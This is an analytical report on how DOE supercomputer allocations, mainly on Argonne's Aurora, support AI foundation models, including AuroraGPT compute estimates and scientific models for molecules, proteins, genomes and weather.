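Foreman reports a higher measured rate for Argonne's weather model AERIS, which ran at 10.21 exaflops on 120,960 GPUs. Software treats each of the six physical GPUs in an Aurora node as two, so Foreman counts 12 per node, and the run used 10,080 nodes. That is about 169 teraflops per physical GPU, which lowers the estimate for the 7-billion-parameter model to 23,000 node-hours.

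| Model | Tokens | Node-hours at 100 teraflops per GPU | Node-hours at 169 teraflops per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 39,000 | 23,000 |
| 2 billion parameters | 7 trillion | 39,000 | 23,000 |
| 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 390,000 | 230,000 |
| 400 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 2.2 million | 1.3 million |
| 400 billion parameters | 8 trillion | 8.9 million | 5.3 million |

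The amount of training text mostly determines whether the 2026 award is large enough for the biggest model. ALCF reports that the team aims for about 2 trillion tokens per model. With that much text, training a 400-billion-parameter model would fit within the award's 3 million node-hours at either the assumed or the measured rate. But that is five tokens per parameter, and a common rule of thumb is about 20, or 8 trillion tokens for this model. Training on 8 trillion tokens would take about three times the award at the assumed rate and 1.8 times at the measured one, so the team would need at least one more award of the same size, or a smaller model.

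These estimates are probably too low. AERIS is a different kind of model, and Foreman's figure comes from a demonstration of speed, so months of ordinary training would likely be slower. The estimates also leave out failed runs, tests and fine-tuning. Foreman mentions unstable hardware at more than 10,000 nodes, network problems and a file system that slows down when other users are busy.

By the same arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter run and the two 2-billion-parameter runs together should have taken between 69,000 and 117,000 node-hours, or 9 to 15 percent of the first award's Aurora time for 2025. ALCF reports that pretraining used most of the project's computing. The rest of the award may have gone to failed or experimental runs or to models the team has not described, or it may have gone unused. The award would have been large enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model.

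### Should Argonne's own project get this much?

AuroraGPT is a project of Argonne National Laboratory, which hosts the machine. Thakur and Foreman both list Papka, ALCF's director, among the people who plan the project, and the director has a seat on INCITE's awards committee. Argonne's announcement describes review by expert panels but does not cover conflicts of interest, so it is unclear whether Papka stepped aside when the committee considered AuroraGPT.

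INCITE's outside reviewers, the Oak Ridge managers on the committee and DOE's final approval offer some protection. But the committee sets the size of each award, and the 2026 award was a renewal, so it got only the lighter yearly review.

It is also unclear whether a national laboratory should train a large model from scratch. ALCF's inference service already offers Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, so an AuroraGPT model of that size would have to be noticeably better at science to justify training it. Adapting an existing model takes less computing, and one team at Oak Ridge has chosen to do that. According to INCITE, Daniel Jacobson's group received 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to adapt a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model to reason about networks of genes and proteins. Cole's work on materials, which relies on fine-tuning small models, also suggests that training a large model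 from scratch may be unnecessary.

The best argument for AuroraGPT is that adapting an existing model can't answer all of the project's questions. Learning what scientific papers add during pretraining, for example, requires pretraining models with and without them. But the team could do that with models far smaller than 400 billion parameters, and would learn more from several such comparisons than from one very large run. Argonne also gains staff who know how to train models on Intel's GPUs, and ALCF expects the software to help other Aurora users.

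### Health records and open models

Among the other teams, Silvia Crivelli's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has the clearest results, although Argonne seems to have contributed little to them. Its project is a partnership between DOE and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more than 20 years of health records from millions of veterans. The group has trained two models entirely on VA data, with 1.62 billion and 13.6 billion parameters, and is now fine-tuning them for four clinical uses.

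INCITE's summary credits an INCITE award for these models but doesn't name the machine. The machine was probably Frontier, since the group's 2024 award of 200,000 node-hours was for Frontier only.

Both models can process only 4,096 tokens at a time. An average patient's history often exceeds 126,000 tokens, so a model can process only about 3 percent of it at once. For 2026, the group plans a 100-billion-parameter model that can process much longer records, and wants to use it to identify patients at high risk of suicide and to predict how frailty progresses. The group also plans to develop ways to explain the model's output to doctors.

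Only 100,000 of the project's 800,000 node-hours for 2026 are on Aurora, so most of the training will presumably run on Frontier again. INCITE's summary does not explain how the project complies with the program's ban on identifiable personal data.

Abhinav Bhatele of the University of Maryland also received most of his computing time at Oak Ridge. For 2024, INCITE gave his team 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, 100,000 on Polaris and 50,000 on Aurora to train new kinds of neural networks at large scale and make them openly available. Aurora was not yet fully open that year, so the team may have used few of its hours there.

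### Better ways to train

The ALCC awards for 2025–26 went mostly to research on training methods. Zheng Zhang of UC Santa Barbara received the most Aurora time of the group. Zhang's project is motivated by the concern that pretraining a very large scientific model could take so much time and energy that a team gets only one attempt and has to correct any mistakes during fine-tuning.

Zhang's approach is to compress the model while it trains. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, and the product of much smaller tables can approximate each one. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while a 4,096-by-256 table and a 256-by-4,096 table together have about 2.1 million, an eighth as many. Zhang's tensor methods are more elaborate but use the same idea. The smaller tables may not be able to represent everything the large one could,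 so the team plans to compare its method with ordinary pretraining on public language models. The award covers the second year of a three-year project. One of the co-investigators, Franck Cappello, also helps lead AuroraGPT's evaluation group.

Kibaek Kim of Argonne works on federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together. Each institution keeps its data and shares only the changes that training makes to the model, but these changes are very large to send and can reveal something about the data. Kim's team plans to compress the changes and remove unneeded parts of the model. It will also use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to hide the influence of any single record.

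Language is one of Kim's four test areas, along with X-ray images, energy use in buildings and the electric grid. The team has time on four DOE machines at three centers, which should let it try training a model across several supercomputers.

Harshitha Menon's team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wants models that can write code to run on thousands of processors in parallel. Existing models were not designed for this, and the code they write can be correct but far too slow. The team therefore plans to train on records of how fast programs ran, as well as on code and documentation. It also plans to trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Bhatele is a co-investigator.

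DOE wrote its summaries when these awards began in July 2025, so they contain no results. We found no list of the 2026–27 ALCC winners, although those projects should have started in July 2026.

### Oumi and research on alignment

Oumi, a public benefit corporation, is the only company in the table. Its project, "Causal Online Alignment for Reliable Foundation Models", received 100,000 node-hours (400,000 GPU-hours) on Polaris and 147,500 node-hours on Perlmutter. Emmanouil Koukoumidis leads it with researchers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the University of Washington, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon.

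DOE's fact sheet for the project has no summary, so the title is the main clue to its content. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. "Online" usually means training on new answers from the model as it changes, instead of on a fixed set collected beforehand. The meaning of "causal" is less clear.

Oumi's project is the only one of the 25 ALCC projects in ALCF's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* with "alignment" in its title. None of the 16 ALCC projects that ALCF listed for the previous year mentions AI alignment, safety or evaluation in its title. None of INCITE's projects at Argonne for 2026, the latest year, appears to be mainly about these topics.

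Counting by title and main purpose misses some relevant work. AuroraGPT has a group for evaluation and safety, Menon's team is studying how training data shapes a model's output, and Crivelli's team wants its models to be explainable. The award documents do not list separate hours for this work.

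## Which teams building scientific foundation models received time, and what did they produce?

Scientific foundation models learn from other kinds of data than the text that chat models mainly learn from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a computer can store it as a string in a 20-letter alphabet, and DNA needs only four letters. The methods that train a language model to predict words therefore also work on proteins and genomes. Models of molecules usually learn from the positions of atoms, and weather models from maps of temperature and wind. Researchers have to test a new protein in an experiment, compare a predicted force on an atom with a more exact calculation, and compare a forecast with the weather that followed.

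INCITE gave five such projects a total of 4.05 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026:

| Leader and institution | Aurora node-hours | Method | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Philip Piquemal, Sorbonne University (or Anouar Benali, Qubit Pharmaceuticals) | 1,300,000 | Run quantum simulations of RNA and metals, then train FeNNix-Bio on them | Earlier model and quantum data |
| Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan, University of Michigan | 1,000,000 | Train on several kinds of materials data at once | Earlier battery model, trained on Polaris |
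| Arvind Ramanathan, Argonne | 800,000 | Combine generative models and simulations to design drugs for proteins without a fixed shape | Plan only |
| Rama Ranganathan, University of Chicago | 550,000 | Generate proteins from written descriptions with BioM3 | Working proteins, but no figures |
| Azton Wells, Argonne | 400,000 | Train a language model on whole chromosomes | Plan only |

### Molecules and materials

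FeNNix-Bio predicts how atoms move. A molecular simulation calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats these steps, often millions of times. Like part of Nakano's software, FeNNix-Bio calculates the forces with a neural network instead of a slow quantum calculation. The network was trained on quantum calculations of smaller systems.

Benali, Plé and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Accuracy Limit of Foundation Neural Network Models*, argue that biology needs its own foundation model. They consider MACE, an earlier model mainly for materials, too slow and inaccurate for large biological molecules. FeNNix-Bio1 can also simulate chemical reactions, and it runs more than ten times as fast as the best MACE models, according to *The Convergence Frontier* (2026).

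The team's earlier work at Argonne suggests how it will use its new award. According to ALCF's *2025 Science Report* (2025), the team first trained a model on data for millions of molecular structures from density functional theory, an approximate quantum method that needs fairly little computing time. It then used Aurora to run quantum Monte Carlo, a much more accurate method, on 2,000 arrangements of atoms, and fine-tuned the model on the results. ALCF reports that models trained on both kinds of data did better on standard tests than models trained on only one, but its summary gives no error figures.

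For 2026, the team plans more Monte Carlo calculations, this time on riboswitches and on drugs that contain metals, such as the chemotherapy drug cisplatin. Riboswitches are pieces of RNA that turn genes on or off when a particular molecule or metal ion binds to them, which makes them possible targets for antibiotics. INCITE does not divide the 1.3 million node-hours between simulation and training, but most will probably go to the quantum simulations, the most demanding part of the plan. The team intends to make the resulting platform public.

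It is unclear who leads the project. INCITE's November 2025 announcement names Benali as the leader, but the fact sheet names Piquemal and does not list Benali as a co-investigator. The leader may have changed after the award, since both worked on the 2025 paper and the fact sheet includes two other Qubit researchers.

Viswanathan's team at Michigan used Polaris to train what ALCF calls one of the largest molecular foundation models to date. The model predicts the properties of battery electrolytes, which carry ions between the electrodes. The team then moved to Aurora to train a model of molecular crystals for the electrodes. Its training data covers billions of molecules.

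ALCF reports that the models are faster and more accurate than conventional methods and that the team checked them against experiments. But it gives no measurements and names no battery material that the models helped discover. The 2026 award extends the work to other uses, including electronics. The new model will be multimodal, meaning it can process several kinds of information together, but INCITE does not list them.

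### Proteins

BioM3 designs a protein from a written description of what the protein should do. INCITE describes three stages:

1. The team trains the model on protein sequences and scientific literature. The model turns each protein and each text into a list of numbers. Through a method called contrastive learning, the lists become similar when a protein and a text belong together and different when they do not.
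2. The team refines the numbers for the text to make them easier to interpret. INCITE gives no details, but this step probably also brings them closer to the numbers for real proteins, since a text and its protein will not match exactly after the first stage.
3. A diffusion model generates the protein. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a sequence of amino acids is left. The numbers for the text guide each step.

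Researchers then have to make and test the proteins. INCITE reports that BioM3's designs worked as the prompts specified, in laboratory glassware and in living organisms, and included many different solutions to the same biological task. But its summary does not give the number of designs tested, the share that worked or the functions the team asked for.

Those numbers matter because even a good method can fail most of the time. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), researchers used another text-guided model, Prompteina, to design proteins that would attach to a target called GM2A. Nine of the 89 designs they tested attached, or about 10 percent. Readers can't tell which model is better without similar figures for BioM3.

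INCITE also calls BioM3 the first multimodal generative model that can design proteins from natural language. That is doubtful, since *A Text-guided Protein Design Framework* (2023) had already proposed using text to guide protein design, though the claim may hold under a narrower definition. The 2026 award is for making BioM3 larger and more general.

In 2024, an Argonne-led team presented MProt-DPO, which improves a protein language model. The team uses laboratory measurements and simulations to judge which of two candidate proteins is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the better protein more likely and the worse one less likely than in the original model. Developers also use DPO to train chat models on people's choices between two answers.

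Training and simulation for MProt-DPO reached 5.57 exaflops on Aurora, according to ALCF. The team designed new versions of two enzymes, HIS7 and malate dehydrogenase, and early laboratory tests confirmed that the new versions were better catalysts. ALCF does not report how much better they were or how many designs failed, and the computing speed does not indicate either.

ALCF does not name the program that supplied the time for MProt-DPO. The team must have had some form of early access, since it presented the work before Aurora opened to all users.

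Ramanathan's INCITE project for 2026, FRAME-IDP, uses related methods on harder targets. Drug designers usually look for a molecule that fits the shape of a protein, but intrinsically disordered proteins have no single fixed shape. The team has chosen five that play a role in cancer. It plans to:

- search the literature with a language model for places on each protein where a drug could interfere with the disease
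- simulate the range of shapes that the protein takes
- generate proteins that might bind to it, using diffusion models
- improve the designs with feedback from simulations and experiments

A researcher from the drug company AbbVie is a co-investigator. The project is part of a wider effort, funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, that builds on earlier cancer work at Argonne. INCITE's summary contains no results yet. In the Early Science Program, researchers screened 50 billion small molecules on Aurora in about 20 minutes. ALCF does not report whether any of the best candidates worked in the laboratory.

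### Genomes

Argonne researchers were training language models on genomes before Aurora was finished. Their GenSLMs models, from 2022, helped them study how the coronavirus was evolving.

Wells, a former Early Science postdoc, now wants to build a model that can process whole chromosomes from all domains of life: bacteria, archaea, and organisms with complex cells, such as plants and animals. According to INCITE, current DNA models cover too few kinds of organisms, can process only short stretches of DNA, and take too much computing.

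The second and third problems are closely linked. A bacterial chromosome typically has millions of letters, and the largest human one has about 250 million. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so doubling the input length quadruples the computation for that step. INCITE's summary does not explain how Wells plans to handle such long sequences, or how large the model will be. It lists biosecurity as one use of the model but does not say whether Wells will limit access.

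### Weather

AERIS, Argonne's weather model, has the most thoroughly documented results of these projects. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (*AERIS*, 2025) trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made from observations. The reconstruction has about a million grid points across the globe, roughly 30 kilometers apart. AERIS predicts 70 values at each point: five for the surface, such as temperature and wind, and five for each of 13 levels of the atmosphere.

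AERIS is a diffusion model, like the last stage of BioM3. It starts with the current weather and random noise, and turns the noise into an estimate of how the weather will change over the next 6 or 24 hours. Adding that change to the current weather gives the next state, and the process repeats. Different noise produces a different forecast, so the team can make 50 forecasts for the same period and estimate uncertainty from how much they differ.

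Many weather models reduce computation by grouping neighboring grid points. AERIS keeps each point separate, which preserves detail but takes far more memory. The team therefore divided the map into small windows and spread the windows over many GPUs. The windows shift from one layer of the network to the next, so information can still travel across the globe.

This method let AERIS reach the 10.21 exaflops that Foreman reported, using about 95 percent of Aurora. But the team measured that speed on a 40-billion-parameter model, while the forecasts in the paper come from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The record run showed that Aurora can train a very large weather model efficiently, but it did not show whether a larger model forecasts better.

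The computing time needed to find out is uncertain. Hatanpää and colleagues estimate that the 40-billion-parameter model could finish training in about 15 hours at its top speed, using about 150,000 node-hours. They also estimate that fully training a 13-billion-parameter model would take around 1.5 million node-hours, almost twice the median INCITE award on Aurora. The second estimate is probably more realistic, because it allows for training until the model stops improving.

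The team tested the small AERIS model on 2020, a year left out of its training data, with forecasts of up to 14 days from 155 starting points. It matched or beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts. It was competitive with Google DeepMind's GenCast, especially in the first three days and after day ten, which suggests that GenCast was somewhat better in between. AERIS was overconfident, since its 50 forecasts tended to be too similar. ALCF's *AERIS Earth systems model pushes AI for science to new heights* reports that a medium-range forecast takes about 30 seconds.

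The more novel result is that AERIS can produce 90-day forecasts without becoming unstable. Hatanpää and colleagues report that GenCast becomes unstable after about two weeks at the same resolution. The weather stayed realistic in the team's 3,000 long forecasts, but that doesn't show the forecasts were accurate. The best evidence of accuracy at this range is that AERIS predicted the Pacific temperatures used to track El Niño through the winter and spring of 2020. That is only one year, and the paper mentions a global comparison with conventional seasonal models but doesn't show it.

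The team also reports that AERIS forecast Hurricane Laura's landfall in Louisiana five days ahead and a British heat wave more than a week ahead. Both forecasts are impressive, but two cases picked by the team do not show how often AERIS misses a storm or predicts one that never forms. The model would need further training on live data before forecasters could use it.

Hatanpää and colleagues thank ALCF for computing time but do not name a program. ALCF's science report apparently lists the project as a Director's Discretionary award. Even 250,000 node-hours, the top of Riley's range for such awards, would last only about 25 hours at the scale of the record run. That is plenty for a speed test but not enough for the 1.5-million-node-hour training run.

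### How much of Aurora's time goes to foundation models?

INCITE's readable fact sheets for 2026 list 36 awards on Aurora, totaling 29.3 million node-hours. The five projects in the table above, plus AuroraGPT and Crivelli's model of health records, received 7.15 million of those, or 24 percent. By comparison, five projects that study quarks and atomic nuclei received 5.5 million.

Less of the time will go to training models, because some of these projects also run large simulations:

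| Projects counted | Aurora node-hours | Share of INCITE time |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7,150,000 | 24% |
| All except FeNNix-Bio | 5,850,000 | 20% |
| All except FeNNix-Bio and FRAME-IDP | 5,050,000 | 17% |
| AuroraGPT alone | 3,000,000 | 10% |

The lower figures are rough, since the FeNNix-Bio and FRAME-IDP teams will use some of their hours for AI, and the other teams may use some of theirs for data preparation and testing. A broader definition could include the work of Boris Kozinsky of Harvard, who has 430,000 node-hours to simulate batteries and catalysts and plans to produce "foundation-level" models of the forces between atoms, much like FeNNix-Bio. Including his project brings the share to 26 percent.

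The fact sheets for Gangrade, William Collins and Rao Kotamarthi, who leads AERIS, have no readable text. One of the three probably received time on Aurora, because 37 projects did and the readable sheets cover only 36 of them. INCITE's announcement lists Polaris time for Collins's work on weather extremes, so the missing Aurora award more likely went to Gangrade or Kotamarthi. If Kotamarthi received 1 million node-hours for AERIS, the share for foundation models would be about 27 percent instead of 24.
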